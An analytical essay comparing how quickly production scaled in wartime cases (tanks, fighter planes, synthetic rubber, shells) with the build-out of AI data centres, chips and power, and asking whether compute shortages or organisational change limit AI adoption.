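Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has collected cases in which a war forced manufacturers to expand quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the annual production multiplier before and after each shock. The multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so a company that makes 100 planes one year and 125 the next has a multiplier of 1.25. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

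| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
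| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, the shock raised the annual output multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Doubling the multiplier adds one doubling of output per year, so this range corresponds to between half and slightly more than one extra doubling a year.

Rubber and drones fall outside the range. The low figure for drones is close to the recent growth of the world's whole drone industry, so it probably covers much more than weapons. Production of small attack drones that a pilot steers through a camera began in workshops, without proper factories, and rose to more than 2 million a year. Some of the "before" figures are not peacetime rates. American tank production was already growing 2.57-fold a year, presumably because rearmament had begun.

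An industry that grew as fast as fighter plane production would take about four years to grow 64-fold, the increase assumed in the earlier model of capacity and demand. If it grew only as fast as artillery shell production, it would take nearly eight years. Urgent demand can therefore greatly shorten a long buildup but still leave a delay of several years.

### Synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber grew faster than anything else in the table, yet the industry still took four years to build. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) shows that officials spent much of that time deciding whether to build it. The United States imported almost all of its rubber from South-East Asia, and officials had long feared that Japan would cut off the supply. In September 1940 one of them warned President Roosevelt of this danger and said synthetic rubber plants would take 18 months to build. Jesse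 Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, thought the plants were a waste of money and cancelled the programme in February 1941. He later agreed to a smaller one, but when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a plant to make butadiene, the main ingredient in synthetic rubber.

After Pearl Harbor, money was no longer the obstacle. The government set a target of 400,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year in January 1942 and doubled it by April. The first butadiene plant opened in early 1943, roughly 15 months after the attack, so wartime urgency took only a few months off the original estimate. Some other parts of the programme were faster. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 people worked 12-hour days, seven days a week, and the units that turned butadiene into rubber were running seven months after construction began, according to the West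 Virginia Encyclopedia.

Factories made 3,721 tons of the main type of synthetic rubber in 1942, 182,259 tons in 1943 and 670,268 tons in 1944, according to PSLC, an educational website about polymers. Output grew 49-fold in 1943 but less than fourfold in 1944, so growth from almost nothing is a poor guide to how fast an established industry can expand. The United States reached the 1944 level about four years after the warning to Roosevelt and between two and three years after Pearl Harbor.

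The choice of process also affected the speed. Manufacturers could make butadiene from petroleum or alcohol. Standard Oil favoured petroleum, which was cheaper in the long run and gave the company a market for its by-products, but the process was complex and untested. The alcohol plants were simpler, and whiskey distillers could supply some of the alcohol. All three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and exceeded their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants opened in 1944 and fell short of theirs. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had made three quarters of the country's butadiene, even though the government had originally planned to use only petroleum.

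Even with more butadiene, other constraints held back production. Most products needed a blend of natural and synthetic rubber, which took longer to mill than natural rubber alone. From January to August 1944, milling capacity limited the output of finished rubber goods. Later a shortage of workers limited it, and in early 1945 a shortage of carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber.

Field argues that the government could have avoided the rush by buying more natural rubber before the war. He estimates that a stockpile large enough to replace all the synthetic rubber would have cost about $780 million, including storage, compared with more than $2 billion to build and run the synthetic plants. His estimate assumes that growers would have sold more than a million extra tons without raising their price, which is optimistic even though they had spare capacity. Still, buying early would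 have been much less risky than relying on plants that had not yet been built.

### Building and converting factories

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is one of the fastest recent commercial examples. It began trial production 8 months after groundbreaking, but the lead time was about 14 months counting from when Tesla signed the agreement for the factory. SHEITC's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*, a page from the city's industry commission, dates the agreement to July 2018 and the start of construction to 7 January 2019.

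By December 2019 Tesla's Shanghai factory was making more than 1,000 cars a week (Fortune, 2019), only about a fifth of the 250,000 a year planned for its first phase. Tesla's California factory had taken months to reach the same weekly rate. In Shanghai the company was building a car it already knew how to make. China Daily's *Tesla's $7b Shanghai plant begins trial production* reports that, according to Tesla, the new factory cost 65 per cent less than its American production line for the same model.

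Tesla took longer in Germany than in Shanghai. It announced a factory near Berlin in November 2019 and delivered the first cars 28 months later, in March 2022. In Shanghai, the first deliveries came 17 months after the agreement. The pandemic and permits both contributed to the difference. Tesla built most of the German factory under provisional approvals, at its own risk, and received the final permit only in the month the factory opened.

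Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car factory can take 6 to 10 months in the United States. They put Ford's conversion of a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles at 8 to 10 months. A converted factory already has a building, a power connection and many of its permits, so most of the work is replacing equipment and retraining staff. This is partly why American carmakers could switch to making tanks and aircraft in the 1940s.

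### Can a whole economy grow this fast?

The fastest recorded growth is much slower for whole economies than for single products. The engineer's essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* reports that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2 per cent a year at its peak. China's electricity output grew by about 14.2 per cent a year from 2004 to 2007, from roughly 2,200 to 3,300 terawatt-hours. At these rates, both would double in five to six years, compared with 8 months for American fighter planes.

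A single industry can grow quickly by taking workers and materials from others. If it employs 0.1 per cent of a country's workers, it can grow tenfold by employing 1 per cent, with little effect on the rest of the economy. An industry that already employs 10 per cent would need every worker in the country to grow tenfold, unless each worker produced more.

A simple formula shows why the capital stock grows slowly. If a country invests a share s of its output, its capital is worth k years of output, and a share w of the capital wears out each year, then

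growth of capital = s / k − w.

If a country invests 36 per cent of its output (s), has capital worth two years of output (k) and loses 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year (w), its capital grows by 13 per cent a year, about the South Korean record. For capital to grow by 50 per cent a year, the country would have to invest 110 per cent of its output, which is impossible without borrowing from abroad. Saving more therefore cannot produce wartime growth rates across a whole economy. The country would need to make each unit of capital much more cheaply.

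Cheaper skilled labour might make this possible. The essay adds that energy would not rule out growth far above the historical records, because a solar panel takes only about a year to generate the energy used to make it. The records show what economies have achieved with human labour rather than what is physically possible, but they are a reasonable guide until machines do much more of the building.

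### High-speed rail in China and California

China began opening dedicated high-speed railways in 2008. That year, California voters approved $9.95 billion of bonds for a line between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Japan had run high-speed trains since 1964, so the technology was already available to both.

China had 37,900 kilometres of high-speed railway by the end of 2020 and 50,400 by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026). It added nearly 3,000 kilometres a year in the period up to 2020 and 2,500 a year over the next five years. The 1,318-kilometre line from Beijing to Shanghai took a little over three years to build.

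California began building its high-speed railway in October 2013. By 2026, builders had finished 81 of the first 119 miles (190 kilometres) of guideway, the structure that carries the track, according to the California High-Speed Rail Authority's *2026 Revised Draft Business Plan*. The authority expects the first trains to run in 2032 or 2033, and only between Merced and Bakersfield in the middle of the state.

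Part of the difference is due to money. In 2018 the authority had secured $12.7 billion for a system that it expected to cost $77.3 billion, and its estimate has since risen to $126 billion. In August 2026 an inspector general warned that the project could run out of money by 2027 (Asperin, 2026, *California high-speed rail could run out of money by 2027*). California is therefore a poor test of how fast an American state could build a railway with unlimited funds.

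But the authority also struggled to build the part it had money for. To start work on the first 119 miles, it had to deal with 80 bodies, including 31 owners of pipes and cables, 22 mostly water-related agencies and three freight railways. Each had its own standards and timetable, and any of them could hold up the others. In October 2026, 18 years after the vote, the authority's board was still approving environmental documents for the southern part of the route, according to Welk (2026) in *Special Report*.

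Haste made some of these problems worse. A federal grant originally required the authority to finish the first section by 2017, so it began construction before it had enough land, a plan for moving pipes and cables, or agreements with local governments and railways. The California State Auditor's *California High-Speed Rail Authority* (2018) found that the early start had contributed to $600 million of extra costs, with another $1.6 billion expected. By then, construction had to go twice as fast to meet a new 2022 deadline.

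In China, the central government plans railways up to 15 years ahead and shares ownership of the lines with provinces, which gives local officials a reason to cooperate. The World Bank's *China's Experience with High Speed Rail Offers Lessons for Other Countries* (2019) also credits standard designs, which let builders repeat the same work on each line. A Chinese government summary of the World Bank's study gives an average cost of $17 million to $21 million per kilometre, about two thirds of the cost in other countries. California's rail authority estimates that its first segment will cost $35.7 billion for 171 miles, or about $130 million per kilometre. The Chinese and Californian figures come from different years and may not cover the same items, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

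China's speed also had drawbacks. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Investigators blamed badly designed signalling equipment that officials had approved without proper checks. The government then lowered train speeds and suspended approval of new railways for a time.

### What money can and cannot speed up

Extra money helps most with work that more people and machines can do at the same time. It can pay for night shifts and more cranes. It can also pay for a second approach in case the first fails, as when the American government built alcohol and petroleum plants in parallel. It helps less when one step has to finish before the next can start.

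Suppose a factory takes 30 months to build: 12 for permits, 12 for construction, and 6 to install and test equipment. If extra crews halve the construction time, the total falls to 24 months, a saving of only a fifth. If the company may build at its own risk while it waits for the permits, the total falls to 18 months without extra crews. Tesla took this risk near Berlin and succeeded. California took a similar risk by starting early, but it went badly because the builders lacked land and agreements they needed.

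The time permits take usually depends more on law and administration than on money, so governments can shorten it, though this can be difficult even for a project they support. California's rail authority said it needed several new state laws to stay on schedule, but it failed to get most of them in 2026, according to CalMatters' *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026).

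Specialised suppliers are a different problem, because a buyer who pays more for a scarce part may only take it from another buyer. The rubber programme had priority for many of the valves, pumps, heat exchangers and stainless steel it needed, which angered the official in charge of petroleum. Supply grows only when the makers of these parts expand, which may also require new factories. For example, the United States stopped making the explosive TNT in the 1980s and relied on imports. The army did not order a new TNT factory until November 2024, more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine increased demand for shells.

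Training is less of an obstacle where the work is fairly simple, since a company can train workers while the factory is being built. Denain and Rivière think this is true of most jobs in robot factories. But new teams are less productive at first. Field attributes most of the fall in American manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1945 to factories making products they had little experience with.

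Testing takes time because engineers can't fix a fault until they find it. They can save time by using a proven design or by refusing to change a new one. Time magazine credited a ban on further technology changes with settling the rubber programme in 1942. But builders may then be stuck with a worse design.

Some processes take the same time however much money is spent on them. Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, needs about four years to mature. In March 1942 Congress provided $45 million for a programme to grow it, and officials later expanded the plan to 500,000 acres. Most of the shrubs produced little rubber before they were ploughed under.

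### Would a commercial boom be slower than a war?

Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic as a guide to how fast robot production could grow. They may be too optimistic because governments at war can redirect whole industries. But robots that could do most manual work might be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have stronger incentives and more capital.

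A commercial boom would probably be slower, for several reasons. In 1942 the American government banned the production of civilian cars, which freed factories and workers for the war. It also paid for most of the rubber plants, so companies did not face the usual risk of losing their investment if demand disappeared. The United States entered the war with millions of unemployed people, whereas a boom in a fully employed economy would have to attract workers from other jobs. Finally, the table includes only products that governments considered vital, which were more likely than others to receive the necessary resources.

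Wars also slow production in ways a boom would not. Armies take workers from factories, and several urgent programmes compete for the same steel. Demand disappears when the war ends, which discourages companies from investing in capacity that would take years to pay off. A company that expects to sell robots for decades has more reason to build large factories and train its suppliers.

Earlier commercial booms were fast, but slower than the American wartime programmes. The number of American trucks in use before 1919 grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and Kenyan mobile subscriptions after 2000 by about 1.7. These multipliers are close to the one for artillery shells and well below those for American tanks and fighter planes, though the comparison is rough because they measure products in use rather than annual output. A multiplier of 1.6 or 1.7 is therefore a more realistic starting point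 for estimating a commercial boom than the wartime records, unless companies can convert existing factories or a government takes on much of the risk.

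## Are data centres, chips and electricity holding back the use of AI?

AI companies' computing capacity is growing faster than most earlier commercial booms did. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) That is at least a 2.5-fold increase in a year, well above the rates for trucks and mobile phones. However, the two companies rent most of this capacity, and some of it would otherwise have served other customers. World capacity is growing more slowly, perhaps doubling each year. There could still be a shortage, because demand may have grown faster than capacity.

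### What AI could borrow

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*), up from 100 million in 2023. Hardly any of these people had to buy a device or wait for an internet connection, because about six billion people were already online, most of them with a phone. They could open ChatGPT in a browser and pay for it by card.

AI's text answers also create little network traffic. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes and a second of high-definition video is about 600 kilobytes, so a minute of video uses as much data as 12,000 answers.

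OpenAI also relied on existing production capacity. It rented computers from Microsoft, which already ran data centres for other businesses, and used a type of chip that Nvidia had first developed for video games. This let it start quickly but was not enough to serve hundreds of millions of users. A newspaper's website can store an article once and send copies to a million readers, whereas a language model has to compute each answer separately. Every additional user therefore needs a share of a chip's capacity, and of the building and electricity needed to run it.

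### From the chip to the power plant

When someone asks ChatGPT on their phone to summarise a contract, the phone sends the request to a data centre, where software passes it to a group of chips that hold a copy of the model. The model is a very long list of numbers, stored in fast memory beside the processors. The chips generate the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token they have to read much of the model from memory, so memory can limit their speed as much as processing power does. The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. The electricity comes from the grid or from generators on the site, and a transformer lowers the voltage if it arrives on a high-voltage line.

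The table below gives recent lead times for each stage. The construction time comes from the energy firm Currence, as reported in Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (2026). The time for a whole site comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The transformer figures come from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The chip figure is the wait for new Nvidia chips in spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

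| Stage | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Data centre building | 12–18 months |
| Largest sites, from empty land to first operation | under 2 years |
| Chips from existing factories | a few months |
| New chip factory | usually 2–4 years |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average, 144 for the largest |
| Large gas turbine | several years |
| Grid connection | varies widely, up to 7 years for large sites in northern Virginia in 2024 |

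A developer can wait for several of these at once, so the total delay is closer to the longest wait than to the sum of the waits. But a company that orders a transformer on the day it starts an 18-month building will have an empty building for almost a year while it waits for the transformer. Many developers therefore order power equipment before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them.

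Builders have also shortened construction, the part of the work they control. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used satellite images of 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median construction time had fallen by five months. Large sites took no longer than small ones, partly because builders used standard modules. Meta installed chips in industrial tents before the permanent buildings were finished.

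Putting up a data centre's building often takes less time than equipping it. A developer in New Jersey planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a data centre for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The walls and roof went up very quickly, but late deliveries and the installation of cooling and electrical equipment stretched the work to 10 or 11 months, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). That was still very fast for the industry. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

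Companies that cannot get a grid connection soon enough may generate their own electricity. Currence found that sites relying wholly or partly on their own power made up less than a tenth of announced projects but almost half of announced capacity. Generating power on site avoids the wait for the grid but can cause other delays. In New Mexico, Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus with two gas-fired power plants. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay under the pollution limit for a simpler permit, so in April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and proposed fuel cells, which pollute much less. The fuel cells also need gas, but the site had no pipeline. The state refused to let one cross its land, and federal regulators then demanded a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now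 expect the first power in 2029.

Chips depend on an even longer chain of suppliers. Dwarkesh cited an estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's next chips requires about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors and 170,000 wafers of memory. A wafer is a disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many chips. Factories print the finest parts of the chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the mirrors in those machines come from Carl Zeiss in Germany.

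Dwarkesh argued that the money at stake should be enough to get the mirrors made. About $6 billion of spending on chip factories yields a gigawatt of chips every year, and each gigawatt can earn AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year. Dylan Patel agreed that supply would grow, but compared the supply chain to a whip, in which a movement of the handle takes time to reach the tip. He said that earlier in 2026, people at Zeiss had not believed they would need to make mirrors for 100 machines a year. They had since accepted that target for the end of the decade, but he thought demand already justified a higher one. AI companies earn the profits, but a supplier several steps away decides whether to expand, and that supplier does not expect the boom to last or has not noticed its size.

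Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that such waits will matter more as projects grow. Developers could once rent the few chips they needed. Later they had to negotiate for tens of thousands, and the next increases require new data centres and chip factories. The prediction is plausible, but these waits had not slowed the growth of the largest data centres by 2026. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

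### How much of the planned capacity is late?

Currence expected 30 to 50 per cent of the large-scale data-centre capacity due in 2026 to be finished after the end of the year. Of about 16 gigawatts scheduled, it could identify only 5 under construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, the *Financial Times* used data from SynMax and found that about 40 per cent of American sites due in 2026 were at risk of delay. It also found that several major projects would be more than three months late. The companies denied this.

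Knuhtsen and colleagues think such figures are misleading. In response to an earlier estimate, also of only 5 gigawatts under construction, they say satellite images show the two largest cloud companies building more than that by themselves. They add that most of the missing capacity was never likely to open in 2026, because inexperienced developers had announced it without financing, equipment or a grid connection. Their own forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 per cent for the largest cloud companies' own sites in North America and by less than 5 per cent for rented sites.

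Currence's figures support part of this criticism. If building takes at least 12 months, a site with no visible construction in July cannot open by December. That would make 11 of the 16 gigawatts late, or nearly 70 per cent. Currence estimates a much lower share, presumably because it assumes that it has missed some construction.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which announced projects to count. SynMax reports that developers once said nearly 600 projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026, and that about 200, totalling 10 gigawatts, are likely to. Developers can announce projects at little cost. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had received requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large users, mostly data centres, although the state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Speculative requests slowed after a new law required applicants to prove that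 they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study.

Delays to serious projects are still common. More than a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its date. But late openings have a limited effect on total capacity. Suppose the industry starts a year with 50 gigawatts and plans to add 30, but 40 per cent of the additions open three months late. It ends the year with 68 gigawatts instead of 80, a shortfall of 15 per cent, and makes this up by the end of March. If projects slip in the same way every year, capacity stays up to three months behind schedule, but the delay does not grow.

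The totals are less certain than the lead times. SynMax's figure of 10 gigawatts would mean that the United States added no more in 2026 than in 2025, when it added about 11. Dylan Patel puts the worldwide addition at 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) supports the second figure with images of 40 sites, most of them more than half built, that should deliver more than 24 gigawatts in 2027. One investor had guessed that the whole world would add only about 25. These firms all sell their data, so each has a reason to dispute the others' figures, but images of half-built sites with cooling equipment on the roof are better evidence than the investor's guess. If the larger forecast is right, processors and memory may replace buildings and electricity as the tightest constraint in 2027 or 2028.

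### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Two weeks later, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk after the elections, especially in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

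That is more than three times the 60 gigawatts that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count as under construction, so most of it must be at an early stage, and much of it would never have opened anyway. Earlier restrictions had little effect for the same reason. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had proposed suspending new construction. The most dramatic proposal was a statewide ban in Maine, which the governor vetoed, but companies planned less than 5 megawatts there.

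The November votes may matter more. They came after Knuhtsen and colleagues had dismissed the earlier restrictions, and Texas, Ohio and Georgia are important places to build. Developers also face difficulties besides opposition. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, describes shortages of skilled workers and equipment that threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. Half-built sites will probably still open in 2027. These obstacles are more likely to affect capacity due from 2028 onwards, as developers move to other places, spend longer on permits or bring their own power plants.

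### Is there a shortage now?

Usage limits are the most visible sign of a shortage, but they don't prove there is one. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily restricted image generation because a new feature had overwhelmed its chips. That August Anthropic introduced weekly limits for its subscribers. Because subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee however much they use a service, a company might limit its heaviest users even if it had chips to spare.

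Restricted releases are weaker evidence that a lack of capacity is holding back the use of AI. Tunguz, an investor, lists capacity as one reason Anthropic offered a new model to only about forty organisations in 2026, but Anthropic's stated reason was the model's ability to hack software. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such decisions may reduce demand for chips. Dylan Patel argues that a company that holds back its best models earns less from each megawatt and can therefore pay less for the next one.

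Shortages are stronger evidence that supply is holding back use when buyers cannot get what they want at the going price, as with India's waiting list for telephones. In spring 2026, half of the chip rental companies that SemiAnalysis asked had none of Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips left to rent. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said there were "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute".

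A shortage of computing capacity can be expensive for AI companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the previous quarter. In the securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November, it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

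Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave charged about $40 million a year per megawatt for commitments of three to six months, two to four times the $9.7 million to $18.7 million paid by customers who signed for five years. Part of the difference compensates CoreWeave for the risk of having to find new customers more often. But few companies would pay so much if they could wait, or if they had ordered enough in advance. Amodei had feared ordering data centres for demand that arrived late, but Anthropic seems to have made the opposite mistake and ordered too little.

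By late November there were signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic had returned some chips to SpaceX, which cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers thought some start-ups had rented more than they needed.

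The price indices show rents rising rather than collapsing. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that the index company Ornn put the hourly rent of one Blackwell chip, the B200, at $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis recorded a rise from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn had seen one small dip, after new American rules stopped Chinese customers from using advanced chips remotely. The head of one cloud company estimated that the rules might return about 1 gigawatt to the market. That is small next to the 30 gigawatts that Dylan Patel says the industry added during the year, and it reflects a change in the law more than a loss of interest in AI. SpaceX's reduced rent was still above Ornn's figure, so SpaceX may have been charging too much, although the chips and contract terms may differ.

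While chip rents rose during 2026, the price of tokens fell steeply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, takes this as a sign that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge, but the two prices alone do not show this, because the number of tokens a chip produces per hour can also rise. Suppose a chip rents for $6 an hour and produces 2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost the seller $3. A year later the rent is $9, but better software lets the chip produce 9 million tokens an hour, so a million cost $1. The seller can then cut its price by two thirds and keep the same percentage margin, even though the rent has risen.

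Phillips attributes the cheaper tokens to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that has to turn customers away has little reason to start a price war, so capacity for ordinary requests was probably adequate by the autumn. The lead economist at Ramp, a business payments company, told Phillips that the firms using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest, because cheap models could do much of their work.

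OpenAI describes itself as growing rapidly, but according to *The Wall Street Journal* its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Flat revenue could be a sign of limited demand, or it could result from falling prices. If prices fall by half and revenue stays the same, customers are using twice as much. Phillips reports that use has surged while spending has slowed, as we would expect if cheaper tokens, rather than a loss of interest, were holding revenue down.

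Capacity was a bottleneck throughout 2026, since free chips would have raised use at every point in the year. The increase would probably have been large in the spring and summer, when willing buyers could not find chips, and smaller by December. Someone who asks ChatGPT a few questions a day would hardly have noticed more data centres, but a company that runs hundreds of AI agents all day would have run more agents. OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30 per cent of the capacity added in 2026 and could outbid most others for it, so a start-up could be short of chips while a competitor had too many.

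### Efficiency as a substitute for building

Developers can also serve more people by getting more out of the chips they have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can train a model of a given ability with about a sixth of the computing needed a year before. In the earlier model of capacity and demand, a sixfold gain saves about two and a half doublings of hardware.

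In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to algorithms. He writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If Kaplan is right, counting data centres is a poor way to forecast how capable models will become. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a shortage of chips can slow the efficiency gains that are supposed to reduce the need for chips.

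A sixfold gain does not mean that six times as many people can use AI. In the example below, hardware doubles in a year and each unit does six times as much work. The company also moves part of its capacity from customers to research, and customers start to request harder tasks.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Units of hardware | 100 | 200 |
| Work per unit | 1 | 6 |
| Total work | 100 | 1,200 |
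| Share for customers | one half | one third |
| Work for customers | 50 | 400 |
| Work per task | 1 | 5 |
| Tasks completed | 50 | 80 |

Total work grows twelvefold, but the number of tasks grows by only 60 per cent. The fivefold increase in work per task is not extreme. A short answer may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent that spends an hour fixing a program may process millions as it reads files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes. Customers ask for such tasks because efficiency gains have made them affordable.

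Research can use even more computing capacity. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic spends $10 million to $15 million a year on each megawatt of computing and has brought in as much as $50 million from it. He says the company can spend the difference on training. AI companies are shifting capacity from customers to research, according to the same interview. Chips that customers aren't using can run experiments, so a large AI company rarely has to leave capacity idle.

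Applying the sixfold gain to running models is also generous, because the estimate is for training them. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text it learns from, and developers often increase the two together. If they also reduce the two together, a sixfold saving shrinks the model by the square root of six, or about 2.4. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, so each answer becomes only 2.4 times cheaper. Total work in the second year is then 490 instead of 1,200, and the number of tasks falls from 50 to 33. In practice, developers can cut running costs in other ways, such as training a small model for longer and writing better software for the chips. The surge in use as prices fell suggests that they cut costs by much more than 2.4-fold, or that customers' tasks became harder more slowly than in the example.

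Better chips also help. Computing capacity at the largest data centre has doubled every 7 months and the record for power every 10, which implies that computing per watt doubles about every 23 months. Algorithms improve much faster, but better chips matter where electricity is the tightest constraint, because a company can put them in an old building and do more with the same grid connection.

### How long do AI chips last?

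Railway track from the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, and power stations from the 1920s and 1930s had useful lives of forty to fifty years. The long-distance fibre that investors laid too early was still useful when online video arrived. Princeton CITP doubts that surplus AI hardware will be as useful, because it estimates that an AI chip has a useful life of one to three years. In its example of a crash in 2027, a data centre full of two-year-old H100 chips would be almost worthless.

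The rental market in 2026 suggests that three years is too short an estimate of a chip's useful life. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, yet customers were still competing to rent it in spring 2026. Most of these chips had evidently not worn out, and a chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. This is only partial evidence against Princeton CITP, because owners can rent out almost any working chip during a shortage. In a glut, rents would fall and owners would switch off the least efficient chips first. An owner with limited electricity might replace old chips even sooner, because new ones can earn more per megawatt.

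The short life of chips also makes growth harder to sustain. If chips last four years, an industry with 100 gigawatts of them has to install about 25 gigawatts a year to stay the same size, nearly as much as it added in 2026. Railways lasted for decades after companies stopped building them, but an AI company that stopped buying chips would lose most of its capacity within several years.

A data centre's buildings, transformers, grid connections and power plants can last for decades, much longer than its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, and chips and the equipment around them account for most of that. Fibre networks were similar. Companies replaced the electronics at each end of a cable several times while the glass stayed in the ground, although a larger share of the money went into the part that lasted.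 After an AI crash, the surviving parts would include most of those that take longest to obtain or build. A company that wanted to use them again would have to buy new chips, which takes months if the factories have capacity, but would not have to wait years for a transformer or a grid connection.

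## Does the use of AI have to wait until organisations change?

In 2026 some companies wanted more computing capacity than they could get, while many others had access to the same AI models but used them very little. If most companies can get AI but don't yet know how to use it, the time they take to reorganise will delay AI's economic effects more than the time needed to build infrastructure. Forecasters disagree about how much organisational change AI requires and whether better AI would make that change unnecessary.

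### The case for a slow transition

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method affects the economy only after several slow steps. Developers have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to adapt. The table follows Narayanan's slides on the essay.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
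|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether users work better with it | Models that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

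Better models speed up the first two stages, but many obstacles in the last two lie outside the model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. They conclude that even AI systems that improved their own design would not remove such obstacles.

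Narayanan (2026) has since qualified this slightly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. But he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected the pace to be limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities.

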